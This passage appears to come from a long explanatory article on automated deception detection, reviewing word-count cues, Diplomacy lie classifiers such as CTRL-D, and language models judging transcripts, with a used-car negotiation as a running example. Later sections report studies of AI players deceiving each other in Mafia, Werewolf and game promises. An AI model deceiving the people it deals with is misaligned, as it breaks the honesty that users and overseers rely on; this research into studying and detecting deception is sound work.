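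Across all requests, the more deceptive partners used fewer personal pronouns and criticised themselves less. They flattered the manager more, which the researchers measured by counting sentences that combined "you" with achievement words such as "best" or "hero". They also used more adjectives, although the researchers had predicted fewer. References to time and place made no significant difference.

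The largest effect among the language measures came from how evenly a partner spread reasoning words such as "because" and "if" across the sentences of an e-mail. Ludwig and colleagues interpret a very even spread as a sign of an over-rehearsed argument.

They also measured how closely a partner's reply copied the manager's style. For each of nine kinds of function word, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, they compared its share of the words in the manager's e-mail with its share in the reply. To calculate similarity, they divided the difference between the two shares by their sum and subtracted the result from 1. If pronouns make up 10% of the manager's words and 8% of the partner's, the similarity is 1 − 2/18, or about 0.89. The more deceptive partners matched the manager's style more closely.

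These cues were statistically significant, but they barely helped to classify requests. Using language alone, the model classified 60.02% of them correctly. Labeling every request legitimate would have done almost as well, since 59.5% of them were. Accuracy rose to 70.13% when the researchers added information about the partners, such as gender and work experience. They do not describe testing the model on separate requests, so its accuracy on new ones could be lower.

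Differences between partners accounted for 72% of the variation in the deception ratings. A company might therefore learn more from a partner's past claims than from the pronouns in the latest e-mail. But suspecting partners because of their gender or experience would penalise honest ones.

The labels may also make the language measures look more accurate than they are. The managers were told to consider whether a request seemed evasive, indirect or vague, so wording could influence the label as well as the prediction. An honest partner who wrote vaguely could have received a high rating. The managers also knew that the study was looking for language connected with deception.

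Some of the cues only became clear over several messages. When Ludwig and colleagues analysed just the first e-mail in each request, flattery and even reasoning were no longer significant. This makes these cues less useful to a buyer who wants a warning before replying.

### Slower replies and more editing

Chat software can record how a message was written as well as the words in it. In an experiment described in *Digital deception*, a Brigham Young University news release, a computer program asked more than 100 students 30 questions each. The students were told to lie in about half of their answers. Lies took 10% longer to write than true answers, and they were shorter and edited more.

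At that rate, an answer that takes 30 seconds when it is true would take 33 seconds when it is a lie. A seller who stops to look up a service record, or just types slowly, would cause a much longer delay. Two of the researchers, Tom Meservy and Jeffrey Jenkins, warn against assuming that a slow reply is a lie. The effect on editing was also small. Hauch puts it at 0.12 standard deviations in an experiment of this kind also led by Douglas Derrick.

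The students were told to lie, so unlike people who choose to lie, they did not have to decide whether it was worth the risk. A seller who has told the same lie to four earlier buyers may also type it quickly. Comparing each person's typing speed with their usual speed would remove some of the differences between typists, but it would require a record of honest replies. The buyer usually sees neither the deletions nor the typing time, so in practice only the operator of the chat service could use these signals.

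### How large and how stable the cues are

In *Are computers effective lie detectors?*, Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2015) combined 44 studies to examine 79 language cues counted by software. The table gives some of the clearer average differences between lies and truthful accounts, in standard deviations, from the full results in Hauch's dissertation.

| Cue | In lies | Difference | Studies |
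|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of content words | Lower | 0.48 | 7 |
| Anger words | More | 0.27 | 12 |
| Total words | Fewer | 0.24 | 42 |
| "But", "except", "without" | Fewer | 0.24 | 18 |
| Negations | More | 0.15 | 20 |
| First-person pronouns | Fewer | 0.14 | 22 |
| Third-person pronouns | More | 0.10 | 26 |

The directions of the differences in word use mostly fit the theories of mental effort and distancing. Lies contained more numbers than truths in one of the ultimatum games, but the use of numbers did not differ significantly across 12 studies. Liars also used slightly fewer tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", contrary to the general prediction that they sound less certain.

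All of these differences are modest. The average difference across all cues and studies, ignoring direction, was 0.26 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a cue with a difference of that size has an AUC of about 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. Even the variety of content words, with a difference of 0.48 standard deviations, would reach only about 0.63.

A classifier can do better by combining cues. Ten cues, each with an effect size of 0.26, would give an AUC of about 0.72 if they were independent and always pointed the same way. But real cues overlap. A liar who uses fewer first-person pronouns may use more third-person pronouns for the same reason, so the second count adds little to the first.

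The direction of a cue can also vary between studies. Total word count was the most studied cue, but results ranged from lies being much shorter to much longer. Lies were shorter by 0.35 standard deviations in interviews and by 0.69 in two-way conversations in person, but longer by 0.41 in the five studies where people communicated through computers. These five studies are the closest to bargaining by chat, but they are too few to be conclusive, and the students who typed answers to a computer's questions wrote shorter lies.

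Liars used "I" less than truthful people in studies where they described negative events, and more in studies where the subject was neutral. The two groups of studies differed in other ways, so the subject may not have caused the reversal. Still, the designer of a classifier for car sales would have to decide whether an engine fault counts as a negative event before knowing whether to expect liars to use "I" more or less.

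Variety of content words, the cue with the largest average difference, is of little use in short messages. In the seller's 20-word message about the rival buyer, every content word appears only once, so the message gets the maximum score for variety. An honest message of that length would usually score about the same. Scores can differ more in longer texts, but by the time the seller has written several hundred words, the buyer may have already agreed to a price.

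## Classifiers that add conversation history and payoffs

A message that looks harmless on its own can seem suspicious to someone who has read the question it answers or knows what the sender would gain from being believed. Classifiers that count words in single messages use neither kind of information. Peskov and colleagues collected messages from the game Diplomacy, which their senders labeled as truthful or deceptive. The dataset includes the full conversations and each player's score, so researchers have used it to test whether history and payoffs make lies easier to detect.

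### From word lists to whole conversations

Peskov and colleagues trained several classifiers on nine games, tuned them on a tenth and tested them on two others. The test games contained 2,475 messages, 207 of them lies. During training, they weighted mistakes on lies more heavily than mistakes on truthful messages, so that a classifier could not do well by labeling every message truthful.

The simplest classifiers were logistic regressions. One used the word lists from *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*. Another, a "bag of words", gave every word its own weight and ignored word order. Words such as "sincerely" and "frankly" counted towards a lie, while "dude" and "man" counted towards truth. Place names mattered too. Budapest and Sevastopol, which players often fight over, counted towards a lie, and Berlin, which is safer, counted towards truth. The weights therefore reflected the state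 of the game as well as the way liars write, and the information about the game would not help a car buyer detect lies.

The next classifier was a neural network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads words in order and updates a running summary after each one. It can distinguish "I will support you, not him" from "I will support him, not you", which have identical bag-of-words representations. A larger version, the context LSTM, also uses the earlier messages between the two players when it classifies a message. It summarises each message and then runs a second network over the summaries.

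Some versions also received the power gap, the sender's score minus the receiver's, because a stronger player may feel freer to lie. If Italy has seven points and writes to Germany, which has two, the gap is +5.

Peskov and colleagues compared the classifiers mainly by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for lies and for truthful messages. A classifier that labels every message truthful has an F1 of 0 for lies and about 0.956 for truthful messages, so its macro F1 is 0.478.

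| Classifier | Macro F1 | Macro F1 with power gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.398 | |
| Always "truthful" | 0.478 | |
| Word lists | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| Bag of words | 0.543 | 0.549 |
| LSTM, one message | 0.538 | |
| Context LSTM | 0.558 | 0.572 |
| Context LSTM with BERT | 0.527 | 0.561 |
| Players | 0.581 | |

Conversation history raised the LSTM's score from 0.538 to 0.558, and adding the power gap raised it to 0.572. BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text, did not help, which Peskov and colleagues attribute to the small amount of Diplomacy data. The plain bag of words did slightly better than the LSTM that read one message at a time. With only two test games, differences of one or two hundredths could easily disappear or reverse in other games.

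In one example where history helped, France told Austria, "I am worried about a steamroller Russia Turkey alliance". Austria believed this lie, and the network given only the message classified it as truthful. The context LSTM detected the lie because its input also included an earlier question about whether Austria and Turkey were cooperating. Similarly, a used-car seller who suddenly mentions another interested buyer is easier to doubt if the customer has just asked for a discount.

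### Players and the classifier catch different lies

Peskov and colleagues write that players spotted 88.3% of lies. That figure cannot be recall, because by their own count players caught only 42 of the 207 lies, or 20%.

The figure matches the players' overall accuracy. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that the players' precision was 25.2%, so their 42 correct suspicions came with about 125 false ones. With the 165 lies they missed, that makes about 290 mistakes in 2,475 messages, or 88.3% judged correctly. A player who believed every message would have scored 91.6%.

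The context LSTM with the power gap had the highest macro F1 of the classifiers and detected 38 lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues report a lie F1 of 0.207 for it, compared with 0.225 for the players. The classifier therefore came close to human performance, which was itself low.

Whether the classifier or the players score higher can also depend on the sample. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used only the 915 messages to or from the winner of one test game. The classifier's lie F1 on these messages was 0.318, and the players' was 0.247.

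More useful than the ranking is how little the two sets of caught lies overlapped:

| | Classifier caught it | Classifier missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Player caught it | 10 | 32 |
| Player missed it | 28 | 137 |

Players who had also acted on the classifier's flags would have caught 70 lies instead of 42, raising recall from 20% to 34%. Players and the classifier were both right about 2,055 messages, which implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 98 truthful messages that players did not. Together they would have raised about 223 false alarms, so precision would have been about 24%, almost the same as for players alone. These estimates assume that players given a classifier would keep their own suspicions and act on all its flags, which nobody tested in these games.

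The players and the classifier probably caught different lies because they had different information. Players talked to everyone else in the game, so they could catch a lie by asking a third player. The classifier saw only one conversation at a time, but it did better than players on long apologies, vague excuses and promises of lasting alliances, which players tended to believe.

The lies that both caught were often specific. Half of them contained the word "support", which was rare in the other lies. But two-thirds of the lies were caught by neither, and many of these were unremarkable. In one, a player claimed to be considering an early attack on England and said the receiver's support would be very helpful.

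### Is the power gap a reliable clue?

Later work on the same messages is less clear about power. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) combines BERT's representation of a message with counts of pronouns and hedging words, a sentiment score and information about the game, such as the season and changes in score. Its classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.600, higher than the scores of both the players and the best classifier of Peskov and colleagues.

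Kuwar and colleagues' LSTM with BERT scored 0.490 when given features meant to represent strategic power, while a similar network given general game information instead scored 0.547. The researchers suggest that the power features were noisy or redundant. The two teams represented power differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they give little reason to expect that a measure of relative strength will help in other settings.

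The 0.600 is hard to interpret because Kuwar and colleagues report neither lie F1 nor recall, even though they argue that catching lies matters more than recognising truths. A lie F1 of 0.25 with a truth F1 of 0.95 would give the same average as 0.30 with 0.90. Their simplest classifier, a logistic regression on words, scored only 0.390, less than a program that always answers "truthful". The bag-of-words classifier from Peskov and colleagues scored 0.543, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

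Their training method does suit one weakness of the labels, which is that the messages senders marked truthful may well include palters. It treats the marked lies as certain and all other messages as a mixture of truths and unmarked lies, even though senders labelled every message.

For AI players, circumstances may reveal deception better than wording does. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), AI players promised to cooperate. Some had already planned to break the promise, while others meant to keep it, but the game randomly reversed their move. A classifier using the promise's text distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.76 for one using information from the player's prompt. Only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere, so both figures are uncertain and their intervals overlap. A negotiator also would not normally see the other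 side's prompt.

### CTRL-D and the payoffs behind a proposal

The power gap shows who is ahead, but not what would happen if the receiver did what the sender proposes. Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector, CTRL-D, that estimates this outcome. It is based on the idea that a deceptive proposal looks good to the receiver, leaves the receiver exposed if the sender breaks the agreement, and benefits the sender if the receiver complies.

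The estimates come from Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program. Cicero includes a value function, a learned estimate of how well a player will do from a given position if the players make certain moves. Because players move at the same time, the value of one player's move depends on what the others do. CTRL-D uses the value function to compare several possible outcomes of the same turn.

The detector first works out what a message proposes by looking for explicit requests, such as Austria asking Italy to support its army in Serbia. A parser turns the sentence into a diagram of who should do what, and another step converts the diagram into the game's notation for orders. Mapping messages to actions is difficult even in a board game with a short list of legal moves, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), an earlier study of Cicero, describes it as a technical challenge for anyone measuring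 persuasion or deception.

CTRL-D then requires an alternative move for each player. Cicero generates the receiver's alternative, a strong move for the position. The sender's alternative is a move that breaks the proposed agreement.

Call the receiver i and the sender j. The moves in the proposal are â_i and â_j, the moves they might make instead are a_i and a_j, and u is the value to the player named after it. The detector calculates three differences:

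bait: U1 = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

switch: U2 = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

edge: U3 = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

Bait is what the receiver gains by accepting the proposal instead of following their own plan, if the sender keeps the agreement. Switch is what the receiver loses if they accept and the sender breaks it. Edge is what the sender gains from the receiver's acceptance if the sender breaks the agreement.

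Wongkamjan and colleagues illustrate this with the request about Serbia. Austria tells its ally Italy that Turkey is about to attack, asks for Italy's support, and implies that the Austrian army will stay in Serbia. Italy could attack Vienna instead, and Austria could use the opportunity to attack Trieste. The paper gives only the three differences, so the values in this table are invented to produce them.

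| Italy's move | Austria's move | Value to Italy | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Serbia | Holds Serbia | 0.254 | |
| Attacks Vienna | Holds Serbia | 0.200 | |
| Supports Serbia | Attacks Trieste | 0.152 | 0.111 |
| Attacks Vienna | Attacks Trieste | | 0.100 |

The calculation is then:

- bait = 0.254 − 0.200 = 0.054
- switch = 0.254 − 0.152 = 0.102
- edge = 0.111 − 0.100 = 0.011

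If Italy trusts Austria, it stands to gain 0.054 compared with attacking Vienna. If Austria then attacks, Italy ends up 0.102 worse off than it expected. Austria gains 0.011 from Italy's trust.

These three values depend on the position and the request, not on Austria's intentions, so an honest Austria that sent the same request in the same position would get the same values. Edge measures what Austria gains from Italy's compliance, because both of its terms assume that Austria attacks Trieste. It doesn't quite measure the temptation to cheat, which is what Austria gains from attacking instead of keeping its word. Measuring that would mean comparing Austria's value from attacking Trieste with its value from holding Serbia, with Italy supporting it in both cases.

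In the last step, CTRL-D feeds the three values and BERT's representation of the message's text into a small neural network, which produces a score between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability of deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on 344 messages, 59 of them lies, for which experts had written out any proposals, and on about 1,500 more that a program had parsed.

### How accurate CTRL-D is

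In their main test, Wongkamjan and colleagues compared CTRL-D with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies. They gave Llama the message, the positions on the board and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender, and asked whether the sender was being deceptive. In a second version, called alignment judgment, Llama compared the proposed orders with the predicted ones, and the message counted as deceptive if at least half differed.

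| Detector | Precision | Recall | Lie F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| Llama, direct judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Llama, alignment judgment | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |

Llama's direct judgments caught more than half of the lies but also labeled 412 truthful messages deceptive. Their precision was barely better than the 8% expected from choosing messages at random. In one case, Llama flagged a truthful message from France because Cicero had predicted a different order. A good player often has several sensible moves, so a difference from Cicero's prediction is weak evidence of a lie. Llama 3.1 8B is also far weaker than current language models, so we can't infer much from this result about how well they can detect lies in a transcript.

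CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages and was right about 19, giving it a precision of 0.950 with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 99.9%. Even the lower end would be about three times the players' precision of 25%, but the players' figure comes from the two test games of Peskov and colleagues, not from the 1,000 messages used to test CTRL-D.

It is also unclear whether the training and test data included messages from the same games. Peskov and colleagues put whole games in one set or the other, while Wongkamjan and colleagues describe sampling the test messages from the rest of the dataset. If both sets included messages from the same game, the classifier could have learned the writing style of a player who lied often. The sample may have come mostly from the two games that Peskov and colleagues had held out for testing, since its 8% share of lies is close to theirs and well above the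 5% in the full dataset. That would reduce the problem, but Wongkamjan and colleagues do not confirm it.

CTRL-D's one false alarm was Germany's promise not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre if Russia kept its Baltic fleet focused on defending Sweden. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking the promise, but kept it. A detector that uses incentives can be expected to make this kind of mistake, because people do not take every opportunity to cheat.

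A second test used Meta's much larger collection of games from the website webDiplomacy. Reviewers checked flagged messages against players' later orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and the reviewers judged 72.7% of the flags they checked to be correct. Llama's alignment judgments flagged 6.6% of messages, and the reviewers judged 28.2% of the flags they checked to be correct. Llama's direct judgments flagged 41.3% of messages, too many for people to check.

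This test is more convincing in one respect, because the games were new, but Wongkamjan and colleagues do not state how many flags the reviewers checked. A rate of 72.7% could come from 8 correct flags out of 11, with a confidence interval from 39% to 94%, or from 80 out of 110, with a much narrower interval.

Recall is unknown for these games because nobody looked for lies among the messages that CTRL-D did not flag. If 5% of the messages were lies, as in the labelled games, CTRL-D would have caught roughly one lie in five, since correct flags would make up about 1% of all messages. That is close to the 24% recall in the first test. But the true share of lies may be lower, because some of the messages came from Cicero, whose messages were designed to match its plans, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

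### How much the payoffs contribute

CTRL-D's classifier uses the text as well as three values from the value function: bait, switch and edge. Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested the values without the text. A rule that flagged a proposal when all three exceeded set thresholds had a precision of 0.140 and a recall of 0.429. A weighted sum of the three had a precision of 0.250 and a recall of 0.214. Payoffs alone were therefore not much better than the players at picking out lies.

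Replacing only the text component, BERT, with a related model, RoBERTa, raised recall from 0.238 to 0.413 and lowered precision from 0.950 to 0.767. Lie F1 rose from 0.380 to 0.537. A user who wanted to catch more lies might well prefer the RoBERTa version, which would have flagged about 43 messages instead of 20.

Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report results for a classifier with the same text component and training messages as CTRL-D but without the payoffs. The poor results of the simple rules show that the text matters. The older LSTM, which uses text and history, did much worse than CTRL-D, but the two differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of payoffs. It is plausible that a tempting offer and suspicious wording together are more informative than either alone, but the experiments don't establish this.

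Llama did not use the payoffs well. Adding the bait, switch and edge values raised its recall slightly, to 0.575, but lowered its precision to 0.081, about what random flagging would achieve. A model that has never seen which combinations of values go with lies may treat any possible gain from betrayal as a sign of lying.

### The lies that contained no proposal

CTRL-D missed 61 of the 80 lies. For 41 of these, the parser had produced no proposal. Without a proposed move, the value function has no input, so bait, switch and edge cannot be calculated and the classifier can use only the text.

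Parser errors usually didn't cause this. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that all 41 fell outside their keyword category of deceptive moves. For example, "I'm not sure yet. Lots to think about" can be a useful lie for someone who has already decided to attack, but it contains no request for the receiver to act.

The parser made mistakes with the other 20. In one webDiplomacy game, Germany announced several army movements and called the receiver "a trustful neighbor". Llama caught the lie, but CTRL-D missed it because of a parsing error.

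Correcting the 20 faulty parses by hand raised recall from 0.238 to 0.300, or five more lies detected. CTRL-D still missed 15 lies whose proposals it had in the correct form, so better parsing would help only to a limited extent. The test also favored the detector, because the corrected messages were chosen from those already known to be lies. Correcting the parses of truthful messages might have produced new false alarms.

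CTRL-D did better when Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it only on messages that explicitly proposed a move, with a recall of 0.413, a precision of 0.868 and a lie F1 of 0.560. Only about a third of the lies in the full dataset mention a move, so a detector of this kind can be useful for offers and promises but leaves readers to judge most other lies themselves.

### What a value function would need in ordinary bargaining

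Payoffs are unusually easy to calculate in Diplomacy. Everyone can see the board, the rules define every legal move, and all players are trying to capture the same supply centres. A program can also learn which positions lead to success by playing the game repeatedly. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that their method could be applied next to Avalon, a game in which players with secret roles propose teams, and later to games such as Werewolf. They consider open-ended situations such as scams much harder.

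Suppose a used-car seller writes, "Pay $5,500 today and I will fit new tyres before the handover." The car is worth $5,600 to the buyer as it is and $6,000 with new tyres. The buyer could instead buy another car that would leave them $300 better off.

The buyer can calculate bait and switch. If the seller keeps the promise, the deal is worth $6,000 − $5,500 = $500 to the buyer. That is $200 more than the alternative, so bait is $200. If the seller takes the money and never fits the tyres, the deal is worth only $100, so switch is $400.

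Edge compares the seller's position after a sale without new tyres with the seller's position if the buyer goes elsewhere. If the seller would accept as little as $4,800 for the car, the gain is $700, but if the lowest acceptable price is $5,400, the gain is only $100. Calculating edge therefore requires the seller's lowest acceptable price, which is the number a seller has most reason to hide.

The temptation to break this promise is easier to estimate. If fitting the tyres costs $350, the seller saves $350 by not doing it, whatever the lowest acceptable price is. A detector for ordinary bargaining could therefore drop edge and use the cost of keeping the promise, which a buyer can often look up. It would still need to account for consequences that are harder to price, such as a bad review or a claim in court.

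This does not work for the seller's other lies. A seller who says "I can't go below $5,500" is not proposing to do anything they could later fail to do. Honest and dishonest sellers both want a higher price, so the gain from being believed does not distinguish a true price limit from a false one. The same is true when the seller invents a rival buyer. A payoff calculation would show only what the buyer already knows, that the claim benefits the seller.

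The buyer can at least estimate the cost of being deceived about the car's condition. If the engine might need a $900 repair, paying a mechanic $100 for an inspection may be worthwhile even when the seller is probably honest. The estimate helps the buyer decide which claims to check, but it is not evidence that any of them is false.

Researchers can remove the problem of hidden payoffs by building a market where a computer can calculate them. *Digital Player* (2025) describes a trading exercise inside a strategy game. A simulator tries different prices to find the most a buyer can pay, and the least a seller can accept, without lowering their score. It then gives each side a reference price within 20% of the true limits. A CTRL-D-style detector could calculate edge in this game, but outside such a game nobody has a simulator that can find a seller's limit.

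A buyer's detector could instead take a range of plausible limits from past sales of similar cars and average the seller's edge over that range. The average would describe a typical seller, so two sellers with the same car and the same offer would get the same figure even if only one of them was lying.

The approach seems better suited to a company that buys from the same suppliers for years. Many of a supplier's statements are promises about delivery dates, quantities or exclusive terms, which the company can later compare with what the supplier did. The company may also know the market price of the materials and the contractual penalty for late delivery, and could use them to estimate when a supplier gains by overpromising. As with players' orders in Diplomacy, though, a late delivery would not prove that the supplier had lied.

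## Language models as judges of a transcript

CTRL-D can use payoffs only when a message proposes a move. A general language model can also judge messages that don't propose one, and it can do so without labelled examples. A user pastes in a transcript and asks which statements are deceptive. Unlike a program that counts words, the model can compare a reply with the question before it, so it might notice the car seller's evasive answer about the cold morning.

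### From a prompt to a verdict

The prompt, the text given to the model, usually contains background, the transcript and a question. Banerjee and colleagues split their 915 Diplomacy messages into 102 conversations and gave language models one conversation at a time. The prompt explained the rules, listed the territories that each country held or bordered, and gave the orders that every country submitted at the end of the turn. The question "Which message numbers are lies? Give reasons why." followed the numbered messages. A simple program then extracted the numbers from the reply and flagged those messages.

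Including the orders showed the models what the ally did next, which a player doesn't yet know when deciding whether to trust that ally. In the car sale, this would be like judging the seller's messages after seeing the next month's repair bill.

Other researchers ask a model for a verdict on a single statement, the name of the player who is hiding something, or a suspicion score from 0 to 1. This score isn't necessarily a probability, since far more or far fewer than 60% of the statements scored at 0.6 may be deceptive.

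Changing the wording of the prompt can greatly change the verdicts without making them more accurate. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge 700 statements by people, about half of them deceptive. The statements came from hotel reviews, court testimony, interviews about cheating and opinions about friends. Each prompt described one of seven theories of deception. The models judged 88% of statements truthful when the prompt described a theory that people are honest by default, but only 32% when it described a theory that honest people offer details others could check. Average accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% for all seven theories. Adding passages from the theorists' own publications also made no difference to accuracy.

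Overall, the models were right 54.6% of the time and judged 58.3% of statements truthful. With an even mix of truths and lies, that means they flagged about 46% of the lies and about 37% of the truths. Bond and DePaulo's human judges had almost the same rates, 47% and 39%. A car buyer who tells a model to be more suspicious should therefore expect it to flag more statements, but not more accurately. Stronger models have appeared since, and a full negotiation offers more context than a hotel review, so current models may do better on a bargaining transcript.

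### Feedback and checklists

Banerjee and colleagues tried to improve the verdicts with feedback from a second model. GPT-3 gave a first answer, and GPT-4 wrote feedback on it and then revised the answer. Neither model saw the labels. For comparison, three expert Diplomacy players wrote feedback on the same first answers. Some of the scores below are calculated from the percentage gains that Banerjee and colleagues report.

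| Method | Lie F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, asked once | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 with the most helpful expert's feedback | 0.23 |
| Players in the game | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 with GPT-4's feedback | 0.30 |
| Context LSTM trained on labelled messages | 0.32 |

Performance depended on the content of the feedback. It fell sharply when the researchers swapped comments between conversations, and when they replaced the comments with the words "No feedback", GPT-4 did little better than GPT-3's first answer. A second round of feedback brought no further improvement. GPT-4's comments helped mainly by pointing out lies that the first answer had missed, whereas the experts concentrated on false alarms.

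The researchers ran these tests in 2023 on a single game, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The comparison with the players is also unfair to them, because they did not have the orders.

In *To Tell The Truth*, Hazra and Majumder (2023) used a checklist instead of feedback. They transcribed 150 sessions of an American television game show from the 1950s, in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Four judges heard a sworn statement about that person, questioned the contestants and voted for the one they believed. The two impostors could lie, but the real person had to answer truthfully. Each wrong vote earned the contestants $250 to share, so even the real person benefited when the judges were wrong. The researchers replaced the names and shuffled the contestants' numbers so that a model could not recall the answer.

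Random guessing would pick the right contestant 33% of the time. The judges were right 41% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 35% of the time when it read the whole transcript and answered at once. Telling it to think step by step lowered this to 32%. In the checklist version, GPT-4 went through each exchange and noted whether the answer contradicted the sworn statement, was ambiguous, sounded overconfident or told only half the truth. It then reread the transcript with these notes and chose a contestant. This raised its accuracy to 39%, close to that of the judges, who could also see and hear the contestants.

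A score of 39% means the model was right in 59 sessions. Guessing would be expected to get 50, and luck could easily explain the difference. The claim that the model succeeded where people failed is also weak. All four human judges were wrong in 10 of the 59 sessions the model got right, but about seven would be expected if the judges voted independently and were each right 41% of the time.

The note about half-truths helped most, and without it accuracy fell to 32%. On this show, half-truths were a sign of the real contestant, who could not lie but still wanted to mislead the judges. In one session, a judge assumed that the real contestant had sailed to England and asked her about the boat. She answered that she had not sailed, since boats make her ill, but left out how she had travelled instead. All four judges chose an impostor, while the model chose the real contestant. In a car sale,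 the same kind of answer would be a reason to doubt the seller, so a checklist has to fit the incentives of the people being judged.

### Worked examples and fine-tuning

A user can also put a few labelled conversations in the prompt as examples. With Hazra and Majumder's checklist, two examples raised the accuracy of older models by less than one percentage point and did not change GPT-4's accuracy. Examples helped more in a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues, which Markowitz and Levine describe. Accuracy in that study reached nearly 80% on court testimony but was only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends.

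Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal weights using many labelled messages. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, a meta-analysis of 3,653 classifiers, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) found an average accuracy of 74% for an even mix of truths and lies. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted without further training, scored 1.2 percentage points below simple classifiers such as logistic regression. Smaller language models such as BERT, which researchers can fine-tune, scored 3.5 points above the simple classifiers.

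Loconte and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the model's training rather than its size. Their literature search ended in March 2025 and found only 12 reports with usable results for large language models, so it can't establish how the newest models compare. About 42% of all the reports they included used fake reviews, which have little in common with bargaining. A company fine-tuning a model on negotiations would also face the shortage of labelled data.

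### AI players who judge each other

Researchers have also made language models judge each other in Werewolf, another name for Mafia. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, ran 100 games with eight AI players each. Two were werewolves and four were ordinary villagers. The other two were a seer, who could learn one player's role each night, and a doctor, who could protect one player. After each public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and that record became the label. Every other player gave a verdict and a suspicion score. The program combined each new score with the observer's earlier suspicion of the same player:

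updated suspicion = 0.7 × new score + 0.3 × earlier suspicion

If the earlier suspicion was 0.4 and the new statement scored 0.9, the updated suspicion would be 0.75.

Agarwal and colleagues report a precision of about 72% and a recall of about 48%. Random flags would have had a precision of about 69%, because speakers marked 69% of their statements as deceptive. The AUC of the suspicion scores was between 0.55 and 0.58, only a little better than guessing. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games and the villagers won 10.

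Even these figures are uncertain. The paper's counts of correct and incorrect verdicts give a precision of 77% and a recall of 57%, and the number of statements it reports ranges from 324 to 7,320. The low AUC is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

### Whose deception was harder to spot?

Kao and colleagues compared 28 Mafia games played by people with 35 played by GPT-4o. They removed the roles of eliminated players from the transcripts and asked GPT-4-Turbo to name the two mafia members in each game. It guessed separately for each day of a game, using the transcript up to that day.

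| | AI games | Guessing | Human games | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mafia member named | 52% | 38% | 59% | 40% |
| Both named | 8% | 2% | 13% | 3% |

The AI players were harder to spot on both measures, and Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in such games, but the evidence is weak. The first row compares 58 correct guesses out of 111 with 51 out of 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance, especially since the same game counts up to four times. By the fourth day the result had reversed, although only nine AI games and eight human games lasted that long.

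The AI games also gave the detector roughly 70 times as much text, because AI players wrote about 110 words per message while people wrote six, and the AI games had almost four times as many messages. Kao and colleagues doubt that the length hurt the detector's performance, because its accuracy generally rose as the transcript covered more days of the game. But each extra day also added votes and eliminations, which could have helped more than the extra text hurt. A fairer comparison would have people and AI players write messages of similar length in the same games.

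### Deceiving and detecting as separate skills

Judging players by who wins a game of Mafia measures several abilities at once. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) separated them with Mini-Mafia, a four-player version. On the first night, the single mafia member eliminates one of two villagers, and a detective learns who the mafia member is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote. The detective tries to expose the mafia member, who tries to cast doubt on the detective, and the remaining villager usually has the deciding vote.

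The researchers describe the mafia's chance of winning, p, with one equation:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafia member's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. Suppose the detective's skill is one point higher, so m − d = −1. If v is 0, the villager votes at random and the mafia wins half the time. If v is 1, the mafia wins 27% of games, and if v is 2, it wins 12%.

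Ten models played 14,000 games in different combinations of roles. The equation predicted results for combinations not used to fit it, with a squared error 77% lower than that of always predicting 50%. A model's skill in one role poorly predicted its skill in another. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly in 85.7% of games and Claude Sonnet 4 in 50.6%, about the same as guessing. As the mafia member, they won about 35% and 36% of games, respectively.

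Both models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that deceiving and detecting deception are separate skills. It would be a mistake to choose a model to check a seller's messages because it bluffs well. The results also depended on speaking order and the instructions, which have nothing to do with honesty. Mafia members won 41% of games when they spoke last, compared with 35% overall. When the researchers cut the long instructions to a few words, the deception scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the original ones.

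### Suspicion for the wrong reasons

Models often treat ordinary strategic talk as deceptive. One of the experts who worked with Banerjee and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 classified a failed attack as a broken promise. It also labeled players as lying to an ally when they were only telling the ally about a lie they had told someone else. In one conversation, France described an alliance between two rivals as rock solid, and the model labeled this a lie because nobody could know whether the alliance would last. The small Llama model that Wongkamjan and colleagues prompted similarly flagged hundreds of truthful messages.

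Keeping a secret can look like lying too. In WOLF, the seer and the doctor were on the villagers' side, yet they drew average suspicion of 55% and 61%, more than the werewolves' 53%. Suspicion of the seer was 57% before the seer revealed what they had learned and 49% afterwards. A car seller who declines to state a lowest price is in much the same position as the seer. The buyer knows the seller is withholding something and has not been misled.

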